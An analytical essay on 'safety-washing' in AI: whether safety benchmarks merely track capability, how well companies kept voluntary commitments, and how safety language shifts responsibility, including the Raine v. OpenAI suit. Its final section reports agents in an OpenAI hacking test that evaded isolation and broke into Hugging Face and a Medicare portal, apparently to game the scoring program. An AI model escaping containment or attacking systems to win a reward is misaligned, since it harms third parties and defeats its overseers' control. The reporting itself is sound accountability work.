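People who fear an AI catastrophe object when a company uses "safety" to mean that its model is unbiased and polite. Suppose a chatbot refuses to tell sexist jokes but would help a determined user grow a dangerous virus. If the company advertises it as safe, people who have heard warnings about catastrophe may assume the company has dealt with that danger too.

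Critics closer to AI ethics reverse the charge. In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology wrote that the UK's summit looked increasingly like safety-washing because it concentrated on hypothetical superintelligence and neglected documented harms. He also argued that the companies' methods have little to do with safety engineering in aviation or nuclear power. Training a model on human feedback may make its answers more reliable, but reliable software is not necessarily safe. A program that always calculates a drug dose correctly can still kill a patient if a nurse enters the weight in pounds when the program expects kilograms.

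Dobbe thought that certifying the most advanced models would not help, because they are so flexible that nobody can specify what they should and should not do. He compared AI companies to the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive ordered staff to retest peanuts contaminated with salmonella until a test came back negative, in a case where nine people died. This is a good reason not to let companies control their own tests, but a weak argument against certification itself, since an inspector who took her own samples might have caught the fraud.

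Safety-washing is harder to prove than greenwashing because a campaigner can measure a factory's emissions, but nobody can measure how much research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Critics can therefore use the charge as an insult against anyone whose priorities differ from theirs. A researcher who thinks extinction is unlikely and stops a hospital chatbot from giving Black patients worse advice can honestly claim to be making AI safer. As with ethics-washing, the fair test is whether the work matches the claim, so critics must first ask which danger the company claims to have reduced. Companies usually answer with scores on safety tests or promises about their conduct.

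### Does a safety score measure safety?

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. Several of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, so the criticism came from inside the AI safety community.

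Some researchers suspected that many safety scores rise whenever a company trains a larger model on more data. The company could then present that ordinary improvement as progress on safety.

#### How the test works

Ren and colleagues began with 12 ability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They put each benchmark on the same scale by subtracting its average score and dividing by its standard deviation. The result was a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

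They then used principal component analysis, a method for finding the weighted combination of columns on which the rows differ most. The weights make up the first principal component, PC₁. A model's capability score is the weighted sum of its results:

Capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks among 26 chat models, and 78.3% among 27 base models, which had not had the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A model that does well on one test of ability therefore tends to do well on the others.

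Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, after arranging every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. Spearman's measure compares rankings. If no two models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A result of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 means that they are exactly reversed.

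An invented example with five models and two ability tests shows the calculation. Because there are only two tests and their scores rise together, the method gives each the same weight, about 0.71. Rank 5 is the best.

| Model | Mathematics | Reading | Capability score | Capability rank | Truthfulness rank | Jailbreak resistance rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.41 | −1.41 | −2.0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
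| B | 0 | −0.71 | −0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

For truthfulness, only models C and D swap places, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A company could climb this ranking just by building a more capable model. For jailbreak resistance, Σd² is 26 and the correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. More ability would not help there, so a company that moved up would probably have worked specifically on jailbreaks.

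#### What the correlations were

Ren and colleagues also estimated how much computation went into training most of the models, and correlated the safety scores with that. Their results for chat models include these:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, as a test for methods of supervising advanced AI | 0.89 | 0.92 |
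| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to bypass restrictions | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 | −0.67 |
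| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. A safety benchmark with a 0.8 correlation with general capability is therefore about as closely tied to it as another capability benchmark would be. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability.

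The pattern does not clearly favour either community. Benchmarks for alignment and scalable oversight, two popular subjects in AI safety, had some of the highest correlations. Tests of bias, which people who fear catastrophe sometimes dismiss as safety-washing, mostly had low correlations. This does not prove that the bias tests are good, since a test that gave random scores would also have a low correlation.

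A benchmark's choice of measure can matter more than its subject. A well-calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Another measure, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20.

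The Brier score adds a penalty for mistakes to the penalty for misplaced confidence. A model that is right 95% of the time and always 95% confident has a calibration error of zero, and so does one that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident. But the mistake penalty is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, for the second. A company that compared Brier scores could therefore claim that the more accurate model was better calibrated, when the two were equally well calibrated.

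Companies have used unsuitable measures of safety. One set of questions in the bias benchmark BBQ leaves out the information needed to answer, to test whether a model falls back on a stereotype. Another set supplies that information for comparison, and mostly tests reading comprehension. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported scores on this comparison set as evidence of safety, although those scores had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

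#### When a more capable model is also safer

A gain that comes from greater ability can still make a system safer. If a larger model stops repeating a false claim about a drug, patients who ask about that drug are better off, whether a safety team or a bigger data centre was responsible. A model can therefore be more truthful despite a high correlation, but the correlation casts doubt on the claim that the company's safety research produced the improvement.

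Ren and colleagues had two answers. First, problems that disappear as models grow do not need scarce safety researchers, who should "focus on safety problems that aren't solved with scale" (*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*). Second, greater ability brings new dangers, as the WMDP result suggests. A model with more medical knowledge may give better advice and also be more useful to someone making a weapon, so its overall risk could rise while its truthfulness score improves.

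Both answers are reasonable, but a correlation between models cannot establish what caused a gain. Rich companies, for example, might train larger models and also spend more on making them truthful. The base models help separate these effects, because they had not been through the later training where much of the work on truthfulness happens. TruthfulQA scores still had a correlation of 0.70 with capability among the base models, so greater ability probably accounts for a good part of the improvement.

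The sample is also small: with only 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to almost 0.7. The evidence is weaker still because many of the models come from the same few families. The 0.4 cutoff is therefore a rough guide. Ren and colleagues went too far when they concluded that alignment theory, the attempt to reason from distant dangers back to present research problems, was counterproductive. They had shown that two popular tests of user preference mostly measure ability, but those tests could be poor measures of alignment even if the theory were right.

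A company could show that a safety technique works by testing the same model with and without it, which holds general capability roughly constant. Ren and colleagues doubted that a norm of testing this way would last, because researchers had proposed similar norms before and later ignored them. They preferred benchmarks on which greater capability alone cannot raise scores, and wanted the creators of every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability.

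Their figures describe models from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations can change as models do. They thought that ANLI, a test of logical inference built to fool the best models of its time, may once have measured a distinct weakness, but by 2024 it mostly tracked ability. A correlation with ability could also weaken. If every leading model now answers nearly all the questions on a test correctly, the small remaining differences in score may have little to do with ability. Applying the 2024 correlations to a model released in 2026 assumes that they still hold, which needs to be tested again.

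#### The Safety Washing Index

*Safety Washing*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, uses the term more broadly, for any systematic overestimation of a language model's safety by current evaluation methods. It proposes a Safety Washing Index, a set of criteria for auditors, and describes five mechanisms that can make a model look safer in tests than it is in use.

The paper separates ordinary distribution shift, as when a cleaning robot is moved from an office to a factory, from cases where the score no longer tracks safety. The distinction matters to an auditor because the remedies differ. If a medical chatbot passed its tests in English and then failed in Portuguese, its developers could add Portuguese questions. But if they had trained it to recognise the test's phrasing, more questions in the same style would only raise the misleading score.

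An index of this kind could catch problems that a correlation with capability would miss, such as a model that behaves well only when it is being tested. But the broad definition of "safety washing" does not require dishonesty. A company that used the best available test in good faith would still be "safety washing" if the test turned out to be too easy. That finding may be a useful warning for auditors, but critics who cite the index should not treat it as an accusation against the company.

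### Scoring the White House commitments of 2023

A company can meet the exact terms of a voluntary commitment without making anything safer, or break it without anyone finding out. Commitments are easiest to judge when they have a deadline, a measure of success and an outside evaluator.

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have experts attack their models to find faults, label AI-generated images and audio, report their models' capabilities and limits, and prioritize research on bias and privacy. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy of the model.

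The White House created no way to monitor the companies. The July version of the commitments also applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so it did not cover the products the companies were already selling.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. The team, which is not the one that interviewed company practitioners in 2024, searched for documents that the 16 companies had themselves published by the end of 2024. Two people scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76%. The whole team discussed the rest.

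The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed a year after those three. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models, had the six highest scores.

These are scores for disclosure, which may differ from conduct. A company that guards its model weights well but keeps its methods secret gets no points for security, even though secrecy might be part of good security. Conversely, some points required very little:

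- Companies that made no audio or image models got all four points for labelling such content, or 13% of the total, without having to do anything.
- Every company got a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because all 16 belonged to the same government consortium.
- Every company got a point for reporting its model's capabilities, which any sales department would want to do anyway.
- Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

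Companies scored much worse on more demanding questions. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests covering all the dangers listed in the commitments, which ranged from weapons and self-copying models to discrimination. They were also the only two to show that they shared non-public information with the government. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority or resources. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

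A single scoring judgement could change a result noticeably. Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which supplies data software to governments and companies, because it gets no points in one version and full marks in the other. The average is low either way, since at least ten companies published nothing that earned a point.

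The study cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. A company got the same point whether it started a practice because of its promise or had already followed it for years. Measuring an effect would require similar scores from before July 2023, preferably including companies that never signed.

Some companies declared on their own authority that they had fulfilled the commitments. Salesforce, for example, cited its rewards for people who report security flaws but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. This comes closer to safety-washing than a low score does, because the company claimed something that its published evidence did not support. Anthropic did better by listing each commitment on one web page beside what it had done about it, so outsiders could at least see which claims to check.

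### OpenAI's 20%

The same month, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to solve the problem of controlling superintelligent AI within four years. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" to the problem over that period. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who ran its alignment research, led the team.

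Ten months later, both men resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20%. Managers repeatedly rejected its requests for more chips. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike had complained publicly that his team was "struggling for compute". In 2026, Tech Brew cited a New Yorker report that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

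OpenAI left itself a lot of room to interpret its 20% promise. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the figure. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023. The promise could have meant 20,000 chips for all four years. It could also have meant 5,000 chips a year, adding up to 20% over the period, or a small share at first and most of the total in the fourth year. In the team's first year, 1,500 chips would have been far too few on the first reading, too few on the second, and possibly enough on the third.

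The third reading became hard to defend once OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI could still argue that it had promised the computing power to the problem and not to one team, since it said in the announcement that it expected "many teams to contribute". To support that argument convincingly, it would have to publish how much computing power the other teams used. The evidence therefore strongly suggests that OpenAI broke the promise as most readers would have understood it, but does not prove that in July 2023 nobody intended to keep it.

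In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker model successfully supervised a stronger one. This was real safety research, but OpenAI had greatly exaggerated its scale.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic had made a more ambitious promise in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, and legislators drew on them for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

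Anthropic removed the pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to the company's announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would need help from national security agencies.

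The new policy separates what Anthropic intends to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company publishes goals instead of firm commitments, and grades its own progress towards those goals.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, also called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He admitted that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Many close observers felt misled. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they considered the change a broken commitment, and that some now regard any AI company's safety promises as worthless.

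Anthropic's argument about security is weaker than it looks, because the original policy was meant for situations in which safeguards were not ready, and it required the company to stop if it could not protect a dangerous model from theft. The argument about less careful competitors is better, but rivals were already competing hard in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, so it could have foreseen the problem.

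Anthropic revised the policy openly, which counts in its favour. Anyone could read the new version and object to it, whereas quietly ignoring the old pledge would have misled the public for longer. Still, for more than two years the pledge had given customers, employees and legislators a reason to trust the company, and Anthropic withdrew it without ever having to go through a long pause.

The goals that replaced it are easier to meet. One was to launch ambitious research projects on information security. On 2 April, Anthropic announced that it had launched them, and it replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Launching a project is measurable, but only the project's results could make a model harder to steal.

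Outside scrutiny has increased a little. Since 29 April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint members of the company's board, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. The trustees are more independent than a product manager, but they are still part of Anthropic's structure. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4. Frequent revision can reflect quick learning, but it also requires outsiders to check which version applied when a decision was made.

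SB 53 makes such policies somewhat more binding by requiring large developers in California to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But the companies still write the frameworks, so a company can avoid punishment for ignoring its pause pledge by deleting the pledge first.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies also made costly decisions in 2026 that they had never promised to make. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the kind of training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned run of this type until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

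In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported a further pause in training at OpenAI after more misbehaviour by its agents. Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests.

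These pauses are better evidence of concern about safety than a charter or a benchmark score. Idle chips cost money, and a delayed model gives competitors time to win customers. A company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen something much cheaper. The good publicity the companies also received is not enough reason to call the pauses safety-washing.

OpenAI and Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for the pauses. A company whose agents have attacked another business has to find the fault, if only to avoid lawsuits, and few customers want an agent that ignores its instructions. The pauses therefore show that both companies would make some sacrifices after a visible failure, but they are weaker evidence of what either would do if a profitable model were dangerous in a way that nobody outside the company had noticed.

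The pauses also cast some doubt on the claim in the employees' July letter that no company can slow down alone. In June, Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, yet two of the leading companies each stopped some of their work for weeks without an agreement. Companies can evidently manage short interruptions, but a pause of six months or a year would be much harder to sustain.

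Neither company needed outside approval to resume the work it stopped in the summer. OpenAI restarted its largest run when it decided it was ready. Anthropic paused some training six months after withdrawing its pledge to pause, which is especially hard to explain if conduct follows from promises. A written commitment might have mattered more at the end of the pause than at the beginning, because it could have specified what Anthropic had to fix before continuing.

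### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, including for hacking and for biological and chemical dangers;
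- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The signatories accepted that governments might later turn these measures into law. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that for now the accord has no formal means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government does not appoint a common auditor and that the companies did not agree on a single testing method. One auditor might spend months attacking a model while another might read only a company's own reports, and both companies could say they had passed.

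The accord also covers a narrower range of dangers than the 2023 commitments, which included bias, discrimination and privacy. An auditor could approve every control on hacking and weapons without checking whether a model treats job applicants fairly. Dobbe's complaint about the meaning of "safety" therefore applies more strongly to the accord than to the earlier commitments.

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. It is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December, members of the administration's task force met the companies and set the first deadlines. Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and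 hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

| Promise | Deadline | Measure | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None | Mostly vague | None |
| OpenAI's 20% of compute, 2023 | Four years | A percentage, with no agreed way to calculate it | None |
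| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 | Before the next level of capability | Levels and safeguards that Anthropic defined | None with power to enforce it |
| White House accord, as signed | None | Four layers of control, with no common test | An auditor chosen by each company |
| White House accord, after 3 December | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Whether the teams, auditors and standards exist | The same auditor |

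The December dates make it possible to check whether a company has hired an auditor. But they come with no deadline for publishing the auditor's findings and no penalty for ignoring them. A company that pays its auditor may also be able to replace a strict one, as the peanut company replaced unwelcome test results.

The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, may give these promises some legal force. Its chairman has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies. If a company told customers that an outside auditor had checked its models when it had never hired one, the commission could treat the claim as deception, even though nobody can enforce the accord itself. The commission would have a weaker case against a company whose board committee never met, because the companies promised only to aim for a meeting.

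## How safety language can shift responsibility for present harms

Critics argue that companies' talk about safety makes it harder for someone injured by a product to establish who is responsible. A company could pass an audit under the White House accord even though its product has injured someone. This complaint, that a company plays down its part in a harm, differs from the charge of safety-washing, which is that a company exaggerates the good it has done.

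### Five ways to shift responsibility

Suppose a health chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose of a drug, and she ends up in hospital. The company that sells the chatbot could shift responsibility for her injury in five ways.

| Shift | What the company might say | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Defining safety to exclude the harm | "Our model passed every safety test." | The tests covered weapons and hacking but not medical advice. |
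| Placing the serious danger in the future | "The real risks will come with superintelligence." | The patient is in hospital now. |
| Describing the model as the agent | "The AI made a bad decision." | People at the company decided to sell it for medical advice. |
| Treating the injury as a fault or misuse | "This was a rare bug", or "She ignored our warning." | The company knew that patients ignore such warnings. |
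| Spreading responsibility | "Safety is a shared duty of companies, users and governments." | Nobody has offered to pay her hospital bill. |

Any of these statements could be true, and a company that makes one might still pay the bill and repair the chatbot. Responsibility shifts only if someone who could hold the company to account, such as a regulator or judge, accepts the statement as a reason not to do so. Evidence of a shift must therefore cover what happened after the statement as well as its wording.

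People often describe machines as agents without meaning to excuse anyone. For example, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that when a self-driving car causes an accident, people may talk about the car's poor judgement, although its developers, the company or its operators are responsible. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that the same habit in policy documents can draw attention away from the institutions that build and use AI.

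Journalists can also shift responsibility away from a company. Tech Policy Press describes what happened after xAI's chatbot Grok produced images that may have broken American laws on child sexual abuse material. A user asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology", and journalists wrote headlines that presented the result as a company statement. The generated text included a claim that xAI was reviewing the problem, although Grok cannot investigate anything. Readers could easily have believed that the apology came from xAI, but nobody there had written it.

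Responsibility can also be hard to assign because many people contributed to the harm. *Follow the Norm* (2026) lists this "problem of many hands" among the barriers to accountability. The wrong dose might depend on the people who collected the data, trained the model, wrote its instructions and approved its launch, and each could truthfully say that the others contributed too. Courts often deal with this by letting an injured person claim the full amount from one defendant, who then has to recover the others' shares from them.

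### What three companies write about safety

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic explain safety to the public. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "safety", "harm" and "accountability", and by July 2025 had collected 25 relevant documents from each. Of these 75 documents, 38 were updates on policies and safety measures, 28 were opinion pieces and nine were guides or research documents.

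The researchers used critical discourse analysis, a close-reading method for studying how language supports or hides power. They labelled each document's topics, such as a developer's duties, and its persuasive techniques, such as metaphor. They then compared the patterns across documents, looking for omissions as well as explicit claims.

De and colleagues distinguish responsibility for preventing future harm from accountability for harm that has already happened. The companies wrote a great deal about responsibility and spread it among many groups. Google wanted guidance from governments and civil society and expected users not to trust AI more than it deserved, while Anthropic invited researchers and other companies to help. None of this made clear who would face consequences when a model hurt someone.

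The companies were also cautious about outside rules. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". Google advised governments to change liability law only after thorough research had shown that existing law failed. Waiting would avoid unnecessary laws, but people injured in the meantime would have to rely on existing law.

De and colleagues argue that comparisons with nuclear power and aviation lend the companies authority. Critics could also use them against the companies, since government inspectors can close a nuclear plant or ground an aircraft. Google conceded that letting companies alone set the standards would be "undemocratic" for some uses of AI with very large effects on society.

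The study cannot show why the companies wrote as they did. A vague passage about accountability might come from a plan to avoid blame, a cautious lawyer or a writer who never considered the question. De and colleagues acknowledge that they saw only public documents from three companies and had to interpret them. They also had no comparison group. Car makers may write just as little in their blog posts about who pays after a crash, because courts and insurers usually decide that.

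Wilfley and colleagues found that OpenAI rarely used the word "ethics" on its website, and that its use varied by audience. The word or a variant of it appeared in 31 of 180 research publications (17%), compared with about 4% of web articles. OpenAI had tagged 52 of its research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used any form of the word "ethics" in the text.

They argue that talking about "safety" gives more influence to technical and compliance staff and less to affected communities and social scientists. This is plausible, but "safety" can include present harms, as it did in an OpenAI article on protecting children. To show that the word excluded such harms, someone would have to check which dangers OpenAI meant in its hundreds of mentions of safety.

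### Two accounts of human-like chatbots

*Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI* (Maeda and Buening, 2026) contrasts two explanations for the harm done by chatbots that imitate people. The "safety" explanation is that the chatbot malfunctioned or the user made a mistake, and the remedy is a technical improvement or a warning. The "accountability" explanation is that the harm results from how companies design the product and make money from it, and the remedy is outside regulation.

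The difference matters because a chatbot can do harm while working as intended. Suppose a lonely man talks to a companion app for ten minutes a day, then an hour, then most of the evening, and stops seeing his friends. Each answer might pass a safety test. Maeda and Buening call this gradual worsening "harm creep" and point out that the human-like features that encourage attachment also help companies get more value from each user.

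They also suggest that safety measures can make the problem worse, because training a chatbot to be considerate may strengthen users' attachment to it. They call this "safety theater". The suggestion needs testing, since a considerate chatbot might also persuade the man to phone a friend. A company could compare how much time people spend with warmer and plainer versions of a chatbot, and how their friendships change.

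*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) objects that companies and universities build chatbots to attract attachment and then treat attached users as the problem. In *Anthropomorphism as Social Affordance*, Maeda (2025) examined companion apps linked to severe harm, including suicide, and argued that responsibility lies with a network of people, from developers to users, and that governance should cover all of them. Unless each had a specific duty, though, such governance could recreate the problem of many hands.

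### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his distress. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August, alleging defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family, discussed methods of suicide and offered to draft a note. They blame features that OpenAI chose, including memory that was on by default, human-like expressions of empathy and a tendency to flatter. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" rather than a glitch.

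#### The family's evidence

Much of the family's case relies on OpenAI's own safety documents. Under the company's 2022 guidelines, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests for content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI published new rules called the Model Spec. When users raised mental health, ChatGPT was now supposed to let them feel heard, encourage them to seek support and not "change or quit the conversation". The family says OpenAI weakened the rules again in February 2025, when it removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content.

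The family argues that OpenAI made these changes to keep people talking. OpenAI may have had a better reason, since a person who mentions suicidal thoughts and gets a flat refusal might stop asking for help. The 2022 rule was mainly about content that promotes self-harm, so it may not have covered a teenager describing his feelings. The lawsuit may force OpenAI to produce internal messages from 2024, which could show which reason mattered more.

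GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single questions. In tests with several rounds of conversation, which OpenAI published in August 2025, it scored 73.5%. The family's lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally relied almost entirely on single-question tests. If they are right, OpenAI's measure of safety left out the long conversations in which Adam was most at risk.

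The family also alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to one week to launch before Google. But the staff they quote on this point assessed catastrophic risks. A longer review by that team might have revealed more about weapons and still missed what happened to distressed teenagers in long conversations.

On the day Adam died, Altman told a TED conference that OpenAI learned to make systems safe by releasing them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low". He was comparing current systems with more powerful future ones. The stakes are lower than in a global catastrophe, but for a suicidal teenager they were a matter of life and death. The remark shows how a comparison with future dangers can make a present one look small, even if the speaker doesn't intend it.

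#### OpenAI's two voices

OpenAI published a post about users in crisis on the day the family sued. The company's top priority was making sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also admitted in the post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it announced further protections, which it said were already under way, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

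In its court filing that November, however, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI added that he had told ChatGPT he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. TechSpot quotes the company's claim that his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of service, which forbid asking for advice about suicide.

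On the same day, OpenAI offered its "deepest sympathies" in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) and said the family had quoted selectively from the chats. It gave the full transcripts to the court under seal, so the public could not check this claim at the time.

| Question | OpenAI's public safety statements | OpenAI's court filing | The family's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the safeguards work? | They can weaken in long conversations. | ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times. | They failed when he most needed them. |
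| Could OpenAI have foreseen the harm? | It had learned "over time" that the safeguards could weaken. | It lists "unforeseeable use" among the possible causes. | The harm was a predictable result of the design. |
| Who is responsible? | OpenAI is improving its product. | Adam's own use was wholly or partly to blame. | OpenAI and Altman are responsible. |

Both sides could be right about the referrals, since ChatGPT might have recommended help 100 times and still given a dangerous answer the next time. The family says Adam was having more than 300 chats a day by April, so even 100 referrals would have been a small share of his chats, though not every chat called for one.

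The defence of misuse is weaker. OpenAI could foresee that distressed people would talk about suicide, because it had written rules for those conversations. The word "unforeseeable" may not reflect what its engineers believed, since lawyers often list every possible defence at the start of a case. A ban in the terms of service also doesn't protect users if the product keeps responding after they break the ban, nor does it excuse the company.

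A Superior Court of California (2026) document lists the case among the lawsuits proposed for joint handling, and the court later coordinated them. In July 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number to reach at least 50. The Florida Attorney General has also sued OpenAI and wants to hold Altman personally liable.

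In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement until the facts came out in court, which is fair. It also announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, the kind of test the family says was missing. The tests could protect other users, but they do not settle who should be held responsible for Adam's death.

### The break-ins of 2026

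OpenAI could blame a user in the Raine case, but no customer was involved when its agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own test of their hacking abilities in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

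Safety researchers had predicted this kind of behaviour. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a robot that switches off its vision to earn a reward, pursuing its score instead of the task. The break-in at Hugging Face harmed a real organisation in a way that critics had often dismissed as speculative. In 2026, OpenAI's agents also broke into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. These break-ins were present harms, and people in both the ethics and safety communities had reason to ask who was responsible.

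Fortune called the July incident a "rogue AI attack". The word "rogue" is partly accurate, since nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But it also suggests that they escaped the control of a careful developer. OpenAI had chosen their task, given them tools and failed to contain them.

People can describe a machine's behaviour accurately and still hold its owner responsible. If a dog bites a visitor in California, the owner is usually liable, even though the dog did the biting. Similarly, under a California law in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

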